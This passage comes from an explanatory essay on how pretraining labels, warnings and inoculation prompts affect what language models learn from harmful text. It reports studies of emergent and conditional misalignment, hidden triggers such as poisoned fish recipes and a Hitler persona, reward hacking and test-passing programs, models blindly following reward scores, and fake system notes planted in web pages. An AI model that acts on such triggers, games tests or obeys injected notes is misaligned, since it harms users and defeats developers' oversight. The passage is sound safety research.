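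The SafeLM experiments fit this explanation. Training on only the safest pages raised the attack success rate from 38.8 to 43.8 percent, and in Sam and colleagues' study it produced the least safe base models. Korbak and colleagues found that filtering was much more effective, but they measured how often small models wrote unwanted text, mostly without asking them for anything harmful. A model that rarely uses slurs unprompted can still write them when a user asks.

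A filtered model also has to recognise a forbidden subject before it can refuse to discuss it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The models trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The models trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think a model can easily distinguish words it has learned from words it hasn't. They expect this to be harder for toxicity, because toxic language consists largely of words that also appear in harmless contexts. The leaflet's instructions about buying and writing down names, for example, are made up of such words.

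Filters also remove text that isn't harmful. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compares strategies for filtering pretraining data and finds that every strategy based on rules or classifiers removes mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. The people whom harmful text targets may therefore appear less often in the filtered data. A filter that deleted every page with the leaflet's text would also delete the museum's account of what happened to the Kellers.

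The better choice depends on what the text could teach. Removal is better for instructions on making a poison, because a correct label such as "fiction" or "museum" would leave them just as usable. The case for labelling or rewriting is stronger for the leaflet, because it contains no secret method and the explanation around it is worth keeping.

Rathi and Radford's method also suggests a compromise for the museum's page. In one version of their experiment, they used loss masking on the medical tokens instead of removing them. On the museum's page, this would keep the leaflet as context while the model trained only on the curator's words. However, masking was less durable than removal. When the researchers had replaced the medical tokens with a placeholder, restoring the missing knowledge by fine-tuning took about four times as much text as when they had only masked them. They had expected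 this, because a model can still form some understanding of text in its context without being trained to predict it.

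## When a warning does not stop the content from being learned

The curator on the museum's page frames the leaflet in ordinary prose, without adding a special token or rewriting the text. Writers of programming tutorials do the same when they label insecure code "do not use". Such a warning gives a person a reason not to copy the example, but in several experiments, models trained on the warning and the example together learned the example anyway.

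### Vulnerable code with and without warnings

*Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tested this with vulnerable code, which an attacker can exploit. A common example is a login page that pastes whatever the user types into a database command, which lets an attacker type a command instead of a name. Enkhbayar fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, each on clean code mixed with a different treatment of the vulnerable code. Enkhbayar then asked the models for ordinary programs, such as database queries and file operations, that a programmer could write safely or unsafely.

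The table shows how often each copy wrote vulnerable code. The last column converts the rates to counts out of 30.

| Fine-tuning data | Vulnerable outputs, percent | Out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 | 5 |
| Vulnerable code presented as correct | 83.3 | 25 |
| Vulnerable code with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" | 76.7 | 23 |
| Prose about vulnerabilities, without code | 33.3 | 10 |
| Indirect references, such as fiction about hacking | 23.3 | 7 |
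| Secure code only | 10.0 | 3 |

Enkhbayar concludes that warnings give essentially no protection and advises developers to treat examples of what not to do as if they were examples of what to do.

The paper does not state the number of outputs per condition, but every rate in the table is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30. That is too few to show that two rates are equal. If the counts were 25 out of 30 without the warning and 23 out of 30 with it, the 95 percent confidence interval for the warning's effect runs from a 27-point decrease to a 13-point increase. The increases after prose and indirect references could easily be due to chance. The solid results are that both kinds of code raised the rate far above the untrained model's, and that code with a warning raised it more than prose without code.

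Every output from the model trained on warnings also contained the warning text. About seven of those outputs had no vulnerable code, so the model was apparently putting warnings on safe programs too. It may have learned that a reply consists of a warning and then, usually, bad code. If it had learned to treat bad code as acceptable, we would not expect it to keep the warning. Someone who asks for a database query and gets an insecure one is still badly served, but the reply at least includes a warning not to use it.

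### The explanation from shared features

Enkhbayar attributes the result to how models represent code internally. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable pattern. One feature, associated with code execution, had a strength of 150 to 180 when the model wrote vulnerable code, with or without a warning, and below 20 when it wrote safe code. A simple classifier trained on internal activity from vulnerable code without warnings also recognised all the vulnerable code with warnings. Enkhbayar takes this to mean that the model represents describing a vulnerability and creating one in the same way.

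The measurements don't quite test that, because the model was writing vulnerable code in both cases, and a feature that responds to such code should be active in both. A better test would compare writing the code with explaining in prose why it is dangerous. The features also came from a different model, Gemma-2-2B, because ready-made autoencoders exist for it.

Setting four of the features to zero while the model wrote its answers left the rate of vulnerable code at 88 percent, but setting them to zero during further fine-tuning reduced it to 0. Enkhbayar thinks the behaviour is spread over many features, so that others produce it when a few are missing. That may be right, but it would mean the one shared feature explains little by itself.

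Warning the model in the system prompt that its training might be compromised also reduced the rate to 0, while asking it to write secure code had no effect. The model could still write safe programs, at least in that test.

### What the loss rewards

A warning can also fail simply because next-token training raises the probability of the text that follows it. If that text is vulnerable code, the model becomes more likely to write the code when given the same request and warning. Ordinary fine-tuning has no penalty for writing it, unlike the unlikelihood training that Korbak and colleagues tried, which lowers the probability of marked text.

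Unless developers mask the warning, training also makes the model more likely to write a warning of its own. The probability of bad code in reply to a request is then:

p(bad | request) = p(warning | request) × p(bad | request, warning) + p(no warning | request) × p(bad | request, no warning)

In Enkhbayar's experiment the model always wrote a warning, and it followed the warning with bad code 76.7 percent of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't show what the model would write without a warning. Software could test this by blocking the warning text as the model writes. If the rate of bad code fell back to about 17 percent, the model had learned to write it only after a warning. If the rate stayed near 77 percent, the model had learned to write bad code whatever came before it.

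The clean code in the training mixture should have taught the model when to leave the warning out. An ideal predictor would write a warning about as often as warnings followed similar requests in training. Since the model wrote one every time, perhaps the clean examples did not resemble the test requests, or the fine-tuning went on too long. Enkhbayar does not report the proportions, so it is hard to tell.

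Masking the loss on the warning would keep the model from learning to write it. If the model then produced a warning only 2 percent of the time and wrote bad code at the untrained rate otherwise, its overall rate of bad code would be 0.02 × 0.767 + 0.98 × 0.167, or about 18 percent. This assumes that what the model learns from code after a warning affects its output only when a warning is present. But the same weights produce its predictions with and without a warning, so some of what it learns is likely to affect the code it writes without one.

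How much the model learns also depends on how well the warning predicts the text. Training raises the score of the correct next token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. This factor is 0.99 when p is 0.01, but only 0.1 when p is 0.9. The words "do not use" make it predictable that something bad will follow, but not which lines of code, so training still raises the scores of those tokens almost as much. A frame that made the passage almost fully predictable would leave the model little to learn.

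### False facts that carry a disclaimer

A model with 3 billion parameters may be too weak to use a warning, but Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, saw a similar failure in Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion. They studied how deeply a model can come to believe something false. For each of 24 false claims, they fine-tuned a copy of the model on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the claim as true and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They judged belief by behaviour, such as whether the model used the claim in calculations or defended it in an argument.

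In one variation, every synthetic document began with a disclaimer that somebody had inserted it into training data to make models believe something false. In another, the disclaimer also summarised the false story and identified the untrue parts. Both disclaimers reduced belief in false claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. They had little or no effect on more plausible false claims, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air. A more conspicuous notice, calling the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan", worked no better.

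The models could understand the disclaimers, and when the researchers asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognised that the documents were false. During training, the models either did not use this ability or learned the claims despite it. Claude likewise learned reward hacking from documents that described it as a problem.

Slocum and colleagues found one frame that did keep the model from believing the false claims, even when the frame was removed after training. They fine-tuned the model on conversations instead of documents, each with a system prompt that stated the claims and told the model to pretend they were true. A plain disclaimer in the conversations again reduced belief only in the most implausible claims, so the conversation format alone does not explain the result. An instruction to pretend was also less effective at the top of a document than in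 a conversation.

The researchers suggest that the instruction directs the training updates to the part of the model that plays roles, leaving its ordinary answers unchanged. The 1 − p rule offers a partial explanation, since a model told to pretend that concrete absorbs methane can already predict the answers. However, the longer disclaimer also revealed the false story, and the model still came to believe it. Assistants have also had extensive training in which a system prompt determined how they should reply, whereas few of their training documents can have opened with a notice about false training data, so such a notice had seldom helped them predict anything.

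The same paper's standard method puts a short meaningless tag before each synthetic document and masks the tag. Models trained this way mentioned the false claim much less often in unrelated conversations, but still treated it as true when the subject came up. If the same held for the leaflet, a masked label might stop an assistant from raising the boycott unprompted without changing its answer to someone who asks where to shop.

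### Tags that have proved useful

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment with random tags is the main evidence that a label can change how much a model learns from a text. In the first round of training, the model could learn from questions and answers which tag came before correct definitions of famous people's aliases, whereas the disclaimers came with no such evidence of reliability. In the second round, the model made more use of new definitions with that tag, even though the definitions with the other tag were now correct too.

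The second round had no questions, so nothing in it rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. The model also predicted the words of both kinds of definition equally well in training. The tags changed how much the model used a definition to answer other questions, which is more like the difference between believing a statement and only being able to repeat it.

The researchers also varied how reliable the tags were. The model ignored tags that agreed with the answers only half the time, but when tags were right 95 percent of the time, it relied on them more than on the evidence. It accepted wrong definitions with the good tag more readily than correct definitions with the bad one. Mistaken labels are therefore likely to do real damage when most of a developer's labels are accurate.

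When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the tag had an effect only if the definition gave the name after both the tag and the alias. This is another reason to doubt that the curator's closing paragraph can protect a model from the leaflet above it.

In a side experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues skipped the first round and replaced the random tags with the words "is" and "is not". The model was better at naming the person behind an alias after "is" than after "is not". But the wording made no difference on questions about that person's life, such as their country, even though the model must have seen plain English negation many times. The random tags affected both kinds of question once the first round had given them a use.

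### Model size, batch size and real sources

Larger models showed a stronger effect, partly because a model must have learned who Cleopatra was before it can detect whether a definition fits the answers. In a simpler task with numbers instead of people, a model with only 70 million parameters, trained from scratch, showed a weak version of the effect. So did an image classifier trained on grids of handwritten digits, with a pattern at the top as the tag.

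Batch size is the number of training examples a model processes before each update. The effect shrank as batches grew, and it almost vanished when one batch held nearly the whole dataset. Krasheninnikov and colleagues had expected something like this because they had found that, for definitions with the reliable tag, the updates from a definition and from its matching questions pointed in more similar directions, so learning one helped with the other. Small batches may encourage this similarity. But the models trained with very large batches were also worse at everything else, so the evidence is unclear. The implications for pretraining are also uncertain, because batches there are large but contain only a tiny part of the corpus.

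Two other papers support the basic finding. In *Taken out of context* (2023), researchers fine-tuned models on named news sources' descriptions of invented chatbots. Some sources were more reliable than others, and when they disagreed, the models learned to give the more reliable one's answer. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets such results as the model inferring from the rest of its training data that a source is reliable.

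Slocum and colleagues looked for the same effect in more natural text by revising their synthetic documents to attribute the false claims to well-known people and institutions, to believable invented ones, or to nobody in particular. Belief hardly changed with the source. Real institutions have presumably been right more often than anonymous writers in the model's pretraining data, so their names should have increased belief. Perhaps a source's reputation has little influence when thousands of documents make the same claim and none contradicts it. The same would then apply to a boycott leaflet that appears on many sites without comment.

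### Teaching a model when a label applies

A label can limit what a model learns only if training also shows what happens without the label. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) had to solve this problem for a different purpose in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* They wanted a model for safety tests that would believe any false fact placed in a special tag in its prompt, but only when the tag was there. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on synthetic documents about many false facts, and put a masked tag stating the relevant fact before each document.

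When trained on the documents alone, the model still gave answers based on false facts without the tag in the prompt, 56 percent of the time at the lowest learning rate and 77 percent at the highest. Sutradhar and Roger therefore added ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or a tag about something else, together with the original model's answers. They also added documents about true facts, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. In the main version of the data, conversations made up 5.6 percent of the examples. Belief without the tag then stayed at its level before training, but only at the lowest of the three learning rates they tried.

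The tag's effect grew as the model was trained on more facts. The researchers tested it on false facts that had not appeared in training. The original model acted on such a fact, without mentioning the prompt as its source, 9 percent of the time. The rate rose to 65 percent after training on 100 facts and to 86 percent after 10,000. Each additional fact was another example of the tag correctly predicting the document after it, and the model generalized from these examples to new facts.

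These results are about making a model believe something, and a warning is meant to do the opposite, but they still suggest why Enkhbayar's warnings were so ineffective. For a warning to work, the training data needs many examples where the warning changes what the model should do, and enough examples without the warning for the model to learn the difference. Researchers have also put the framing in the user's request, by having the user ask for insecure code for a security class, so that the model has a reason for the code before it writes any.

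An informal experiment posted on a web forum in 2026 appeared to show that some frames already have this kind of history. The poster fine-tuned a model on a false claim with various introductions. Stating flatly that the document was false did little to reduce the model's belief in the claim, but naming a known fiction author as the source, or citing a credible expert who denied the claim, reduced it significantly. The poster suggested that this was because a model has seen many texts by novelists and many corrections by experts, but few bare denials at the top of a document. The idea is reasonable, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. It used only one claim, and after a reader objected, the poster agreed that the result was largely due to differences in phrasing, or to the model's having learned to disbelieve that particular claim.

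On the evidence so far, a frame works when the model has been trained on data where the frame predicted something beyond the words that follow it. For a false statement in a novel, the rest of the corpus can provide that training, because encyclopedias and news reports contradict it. The leaflet is a harder case because "Do not buy from them" is an instruction, and no fact elsewhere in the corpus proves it wrong. A label such as "propaganda" could instead predict how the assistant behaves.

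Developers could test this by adapting the design of Krasheninnikov and colleagues. In the first round, they would train a model on texts that urge people to do various things, some labelled as propaganda and some as sound advice. Separate dialogues would show an assistant following the advice and rejecting the propaganda. In the second round, the model would see new texts with the same labels and no dialogues. If the labels worked, the assistant would take up the new advice more readily than the new propaganda. This design puts the dialogues before the new texts, whereas pretraining normally comes before any dialogues with an assistant. But Krasheninnikov and colleagues found the effect just as strong when they mixed the two rounds, so developers could try putting the dialogues into the pretraining data.

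## When a label becomes a trigger

Once a model has learned to rely on a label, the label can also trigger behaviour. The evidence comes mainly from research on emergent misalignment. In the original 2025 study, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code that users had not asked for, without warning them. Afterwards the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

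Betley and colleagues also trained two kinds of comparison model. One was trained on secure code, and the other on the same insecure code, but with users who asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned. The researchers suggested that when a user has a good reason to want insecure code, providing it doesn't imply that the assistant means harm.

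This result was the best early sign that framing protects a model, since the assistant's answers were identical and only the requests differed. It is compatible with the failure of warnings such as "do not use", because Enkhbayar counted how often a model wrote vulnerable code, while Betley and colleagues looked for a change in the model's character outside programming.

The protection is incomplete in some models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an experiment in which training on the educational version still made open models significantly more misaligned than they had been before.

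*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, April 2026) reported a more serious qualification. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the educational data seven times and asked each resulting model eight everyday questions, such as how to make money quickly, 100 times each. Almost none of the answers were misaligned. They then put the same questions inside text that resembled the training requests, in which the user was preparing materials for a class and had only legitimate purposes. The average rate of misaligned answers rose to 7.1 percent, with much higher rates on some questions. One model, asked about women and men in this way, replied that women belong in the kitchen.

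The classroom text did not cause this on its own, because models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with it. Nor did the text invite misbehaviour, since it stated that the answer would contain no intentional errors. GPT-4o, however, gave only 0.3 percent misaligned answers with the same text and 0.4 percent with a programming template. The researchers call behaviour like GPT-4.1's "conditional misalignment" because it appears only when a prompt contains cues from the bad training examples.

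### Poison in the fish recipes

A cue can work this way even if nobody meant it as a label. In their simplest example, Dubiński and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to generate recipes. Every fish or seafood recipe contained something poisonous, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, and every other recipe was safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture with 20 percent fish recipes and asked it pairs of questions that differed only in whether they mentioned the sea or fish.

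| Subject of the question | Misaligned answers, ordinary version, percent | Misaligned answers, sea or fish version, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Making a quick buck, in general or in the maritime industry | 0 | 4.3 |
| Choosing historical guests for a dinner party or a seafood dinner party | 0 | 1.4 |
| Being bored on a road trip or a fishing trip | 0 | 8.7 |

The model had learned to be a worse assistant whenever fish or the sea came up, even when the question was not about cooking. On a standard truthfulness test that mentioned neither fish nor the sea, it did as well as GPT-4o had before fine-tuning. GPT-4.1, by contrast, also gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions, and it gave more of them when the training data contained more poison.

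The formula for guessing a document's source helps explain this. In the training data, every recipe with the word "cod" comes from a harmful cook, and no recipe with the word "pork" does. A model that keeps the two apart can predict both kinds of recipe well without much change to its general character. Dubiński and colleagues offer a similar explanation. They think fine-tuning on bad examples changes both a model's overall tendencies and its tendencies in particular contexts, and that harmless examples mostly correct the overall change.

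Their other experiments fit this account. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 80 percent helpful conversations and 20 percent insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time in ordinary tests, but 22.3 percent of the time when instructed in the system prompt to format its answer as Python code. Training on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code worked better, reducing the rate with the coding prompt to 0.41 percent, still about ten times the rate without it.

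Web corpora mix a little harmful text with a lot of harmless text, and the harmful text has its own cues, such as a forum's slang or a party's slogans. A model could learn to treat these cues as labels even if developers add no labels themselves.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting deliberately uses the same tendency. Developers add an instruction to bad training examples that asks for or permits the bad behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. In a harmless example from *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model usually answered in English but often still used capitals.

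The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" also greatly reduced emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that followed training on insecure code and on two other datasets. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. Instructions that did not describe the bad behaviour had little effect, even when their wording was very similar.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method in four settings in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*. In one setting, the training examples were programs that passed the given tests without solving the problem. When the researchers added a request for such programs during training, the model mostly wrote real solutions to normal requests. In general, the more strongly an instruction brought out the bad behaviour before training, the better it protected the model. But developers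 have to know in advance which behaviour to prevent, longer training sometimes weakened the protection, and some models became more willing to follow harmful requests.

Both groups attribute the effect to how little the model has left to learn, which fits the 1 − p rule. Bad text is still surprising after a warning, but an instruction to misbehave makes it expected.

The instruction can also get its meaning from earlier training. Tan and colleagues first taught a small model that an assistant called Bob answers in Spanish and one called Alice answers in capitals. They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, with "You are Bob" in front of each. This kept Spanish out of the model's ordinary replies about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" was less effective at keeping out capitals. A framing label with no obvious meaning might acquire one in the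 same way.

Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude. In its reinforcement learning tests, the method reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75 to 90 percent. It also works on models whose pretraining data included extra text about well-behaved AI. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a 2026 study of 6.9-billion-parameter models, found that a strong instruction cut emergent misalignment from about 7 percent to 0.2 or 0.3 percent, regardless of pretraining data.

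### Similar and opposite prompts

Inoculation ties a behaviour to an instruction, but other instructions that ask for nothing bad can also trigger it. Tan and colleagues noticed that the system prompt "You write secure code" brought misalignment back in models they had inoculated against the effects of insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues found that their inoculated models gave misaligned answers even with a less closely related system prompt, "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a version trained with secure code.

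The researchers found the strangest triggers in a dataset that teaches a model to answer as Adolf Hitler. The dataset mixes 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 personal questions whose answers fit Hitler's life, such as Wagner for favourite composer. All 90 ask for the answer in an unusual format. Without inoculation, a model trained on this data gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time when a user asked for its name in that format. The researchers inoculated ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them gave the name at most 1 percent of the time without a system prompt.

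Putting the instruction back raised the rate to nearly 100 percent, far above the rate without inoculation. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also worked as a trigger, with rates from 0 to 90 percent in different training runs. So did the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Inoculation did not cause all of this, since the funny prompt also raised the rate in the other models, from 31 to 69 percent. With a different inoculation instruction, about answering as a well-known person from the twentieth century, only the instruction itself and paraphrases of it worked as triggers. Developers would find it hard to predict how broad a trigger a given wording will leave.

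The triggers were weaker when the training text was closer to what the model would have written anyway. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give confident wrong answers to trivia questions, using prompts that told it to do so. When another model had written the wrong answers, 21.6 percent of the trained model's replies to the eight everyday questions were misaligned when the prompt included the exact training instruction. When GPT-4.1 had written the answers itself, the rate was 11.6 percent, and similar or opposite instructions no longer triggered misaligned replies. But Qwen3-32B did not benefit from training on its own answers.

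Including reasoning in the examples also helped. DeepSeek-V3.1, trained on answers from Qwen3-32B, was misaligned 6.3 percent of the time under the instruction when the researchers removed Qwen's reasoning from the examples, and 3.1 percent when they kept it. The reasoning typically gives an innocent explanation for the bad answer, such as that the user wants a wrong answer as part of a game. Each bad answer therefore has its own framing, which is more specific than a general notice covering all of them.

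### Labels with no connection to the behaviour

A fixed label can also suppress a behaviour it doesn't describe. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, repeated experiments from both inoculation papers and added irrelevant sentences to the training prompts, such as a fact about the planet Venus. In several cases the trained behaviour became weaker when the sentence was missing, although in one experiment irrelevant sentences made the behaviour generalise better. The researchers conclude that, at least sometimes, part of inoculation's apparent success comes from training the model with one prompt and testing it with another. They used small models and one training run per result, and could not say how large that part is.

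The instruction often suppressed wanted as well as unwanted behaviour. When Riché and Warncke used thousands of rephrased instructions instead of one, the wanted behaviour largely returned, but in most cases some of the unwanted behaviour did too. Metadata conditioning without a cooldown has a similar drawback.

However, dependence on the prompt does not seem to explain everything. In the study of models with 6.9 billion parameters, instructions that asked for bad behaviour protected better than placebo instructions, and some of the protection remained even when the instruction was present during testing.

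### A score that always marked the right answer

A model can learn to depend on a label even if its training data contains no bad behaviour. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice common-sense questions. In every training question, the right option was labelled "(Reward: 5)" and each of the others "(Reward: 0)". The models had to give the letter of the right option, so all the answers they learned from were correct.

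During testing, the researchers moved the high score to a wrong option and left the question unchanged. The models chose that option 97 to 100 percent of the time. When the researchers removed the scores, the same models answered 72 to 78 percent of the questions correctly on average. They still had the ability to answer, but did not use it when there was a score to follow. Models trained on the questions without scores picked the wrongly marked option only 12 to 16 percent of the time.

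Models trained with the invented word "Florp" followed it just as consistently, so the effect did not depend on the word "reward". Telling two of the models to ignore the score made little difference, and they still followed it 97 and 100 percent of the time. A model trained on reward scores also followed other notes it had never seen in training, including "(Quality: High)", which it followed 80 percent of the time.

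A score can become a trigger even when it appears in only a small part of the training data. In one mixture, 61 of 6,000 examples included the score. Two models trained on that mixture got about half of the questions right when the score marked a wrong option, compared with 67 and 82 percent for models trained without the scores.

The score's reliability mattered more. On school science questions, a model trained with a score that was right half the time followed it to wrong answers in 5 percent of cases, compared with 95 percent for a model trained with a score that was always right. On mathematics problems, models switched to following the score when its accuracy in training reached somewhere between 86 and 94 percent. The accuracy of labels for quoted and sincere harm could fall on opposite sides of that range, as it did in the earlier illustration based on GPT-4's error rates. A model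 might then learn to trust the label "mention" almost blindly while paying little attention to "use".

Jia and Wu asked their models the same eight everyday questions that Dubiński and colleagues used and found no broad misalignment. A model can therefore depend on a label without harm, unless the label is wrong or the behaviour it triggers is bad.

### Moving the label to expose it

Ordinary tests miss this dependence. When test questions carry correct scores, solving the problem and following the score give the same answer, and when they carry no scores, the model can still solve the problem. The two strategies give different answers only when the score favors a wrong option. Removing the scores did reveal a problem on the mathematics questions, but almost none on the common-sense questions. As the training scores became fully reliable, accuracy on the mathematics questions without scores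 fell from over 80 percent to between 32 and 41 percent.

Jia and Wu turn this into an audit with four steps:

1. List every field the model can see, such as scores, quality labels and source addresses.
2. For each test question, make versions with the field removed, on the right option, on a wrong option and on every option, and change nothing else.
3. Record how often the model is right in each version and how often it follows the field. Do the same for a model trained without the field.
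4. Compare the versions to see whether good performance hides dependence on the field.

Developers could adapt the audit to framing labels, which do not mark a right option, by moving the label between documents. They could give an assistant the text of the 1934 leaflet under the museum's label, under the party's label and with no label, and ask each time where to shop in the town. If it recommended avoiding the minority's shops only under one label, that label would be a trigger. Given the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, developers could also try labels with similar words, opposite meanings and the same sentence structure.

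Rare behaviour takes many samples to find. If 7.1 percent of answers are misaligned, a sample of 100 will almost certainly include one. At 0.41 percent, the chance that 100 answers include at least one is 1 − 0.9959^100, or about 34 percent, and raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 730 answers for each cue.

Moving labels also works only for labels that auditors know about. Someone who had never seen the poisoned recipes would have little reason to ask about fishing trips. A separate file recording which training documents are harmful, and where they came from, would help even if the model never saw it. Auditors could look for words and formats that the harmful documents share, then test the model with them.

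### Who can write the label

Conditional training is meant to make a label switch behaviour, and SafeLM's warning token also relies on such a connection. Dubiński and colleagues think the methods they tested may still be worth using, because these often remove misalignment in ordinary use and make it rarer even when a cue is present. The danger is that the wrong person could write the label, or that innocent text could resemble it and trigger the same behaviour.

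Malicious users would look for a trigger, and they would try an instruction to be evil early. Honest users are more likely to set off a label that describes an educational use, because teachers prepare class materials and curators ask for help with exhibitions about propaganda. If developers placed "shown in a museum as evidence" before thousands of hateful leaflets, a curator's ordinary request might resemble the label closely enough to make the model write like the leaflets. A label made of words people rarely write would be safer in this respect than a natural description of the framing.

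Developers can also teach the model where a label stops applying. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) set aside 5 percent of the data as clean examples and repeated them until they made up a quarter of training. They gave these examples varied ordinary prompts, including some that contradicted the inoculation instruction, and inoculated everything else. The unwanted behaviour appeared much less often under unrelated prompts than with standard inoculation, and the models kept more of what they were supposed to learn.

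Inoculating some clean examples by mistake did little harm, but leaving bad examples among the clean ones made the behaviour appear in ordinary use. By analogy, a developer unsure whether a page quotes propaganda or spreads it would do better to label it as propaganda.

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace the text label with a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. They first train the adapter to produce the bad behaviour, then attach it while the model learns from the mixed data and remove it afterwards. In their tests, models trained with ordinary inoculation misbehaved after prompts such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant". The simplest kind of adapter left no new triggers of this sort, but the model also learned less of the wanted behaviour.

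All of these researchers fine-tuned existing models, mostly finished assistants, on thousands of examples. Neither Dubiński and colleagues nor Jia and Wu tested labels in pretraining, where labels would appear at the start of billions of very different documents and extensive post-training would follow. That variety might keep triggers narrow, as varied prompts did for Dymkiewicz and colleagues. Inoculation may also be weaker in pretraining. Riché and colleagues note that it has little effect on base models, which follow instructions unreliably. But labels from pretraining can have a lasting influence, as web addresses did in Gao and colleagues' model even after the cooldown.

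Restricting who can supply the label is a more direct safeguard. Dymkiewicz and colleagues trained models to show the unwanted behaviour only when the inoculation instruction came with a particular password. Wrong or altered passwords brought out much less of it, and so did the right password without the instruction. Software could delete the password from users' messages before the model received them. This would not protect a model whose weights are public, since anyone running it could skip the deletion. Someone could also leak the password. Developers could avoid relying on a secret by supplying the label through a separate input that no prompt can set.

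## Keeping labels in a separate input

A label written as ordinary text is easy to fake, because anyone who can add text to a prompt can write one. The software around a model can usually distinguish the user's words from those of a web page, but Penman (2026) points out in *Semantic Overlays* that the software can pass this information to the model only as more text. Special tokens at the start of a user's turn are harder to forge, but they do not mark anything inside the turn. A web page can therefore contain a false "system note" that looks exactly like a real one.

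A long passage can also outweigh a genuine label. Attention is how a model weighs earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. According to *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026), if a model weighed all tokens equally, a prompt's share of attention would shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of tokens so far. A ten-token label would get 10 percent of the attention after 100 tokens and 1 percent after 1,000. Real models do not weigh tokens equally, so this is only a rough guide. Increasing attention to the prompt made a model follow the prompt's instructions better, but the model also started repeating them in its replies.

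### How Mancelle-3B gets its labels

In November 2026, Castillo and colleagues introduced Mancelle-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters whose labels never enter the text. They prepared the labels in four steps:

1. Cut each web document into segments of 128 tokens.
2. Run each segment separately through another model, Google's Gemma 3, and use a sparse autoencoder to break its internal activity into 65,536 features.
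3. Discard features that are too rare, too common or hard to interpret, then group the rest by meaning. The final vocabulary has 844 groups, each with a short description.
4. For each segment, choose up to 48 groups that were active as positive labels and up to 48 that were inactive as negative labels.

The vocabulary is large because developers can't know in advance what they will want to control. If they used a single pair of good and bad tokens, as Korbak and colleagues did, they would have to retrain the model to control anything else. But the labels are far from perfect. GPT-5.6 Luna judged which features were good enough to keep, and the researchers agreed with its judgments about 80 percent of the time when they checked 150 features by hand.

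Mancelle has an encoder that processes the labels and a decoder, of equal depth and width, that processes and generates the text. At every layer, the decoder can use the encoder's output for the current segment's labels. The encoder receives nothing from the decoder, so text in the prompt cannot change how the encoder interprets a label. Each segment also has its own labels, so a label's influence does not weaken as the document gets longer.

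The decoder learns from the usual next-token penalty, with the labels as an additional input:

penalty = average of −log p(next token | earlier text, labels)

The model also learns to predict the next segment's labels, a task weighted a tenth as much in training. It needs to do this because nobody can label text before it is written. When Mancelle writes, it predicts labels for the next segment, writes the segment with those labels as input, and repeats. A person or program can steer it by replacing some or all of the predicted labels.

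### When a label is worth using

Nothing in this design forces the decoder to use the labels. It learns to use them only where they reduce the penalty, and Castillo and colleagues show how large that reduction can be:

I(next; labels | text) = H(next | text) − H(next | text, labels)

H is entropy, here the lowest average penalty a predictor could achieve with the given information. The left side is the conditional mutual information, the information the labels add about the next words beyond what the earlier text provides.

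In the earlier example of the novel and the manual, if all continuations except the harmful one count as one alternative, an ideal predictor's average penalty is 0.38 without a label and 0.18 with one, so the label reduces the penalty by 0.20. If the earlier text had already made clear that the document was a novel, the penalty would be 0.67 with or without the label, so training would not push the decoder to use it.

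Mukherjee and colleagues similarly expect provenance to help where several answers are valid and metadata can decide between them. For example, a publication date can show who "the president" refers to.

Ordinary documents are fairly predictable, so labels add little. The researchers therefore cut the documents at 15 percent of the boundaries between segments and shuffled the continuations. The museum page's opening sentence might then be spliced to part of a recipe for leek soup, which a label for cooking would predict better than the earlier text does. The negative labels at a splice are for features that were strong in the original continuation but are missing from the new one, which in this example might include political persecution.

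In a comparison of smaller models, splicing made Mancelle's steering 12.2 percent stronger at the highest setting, without making its writing less fluent. Splicing seemed to weaken steering in models without an encoder, which had no labels to use instead.

### Stronger steering and weaker general ability

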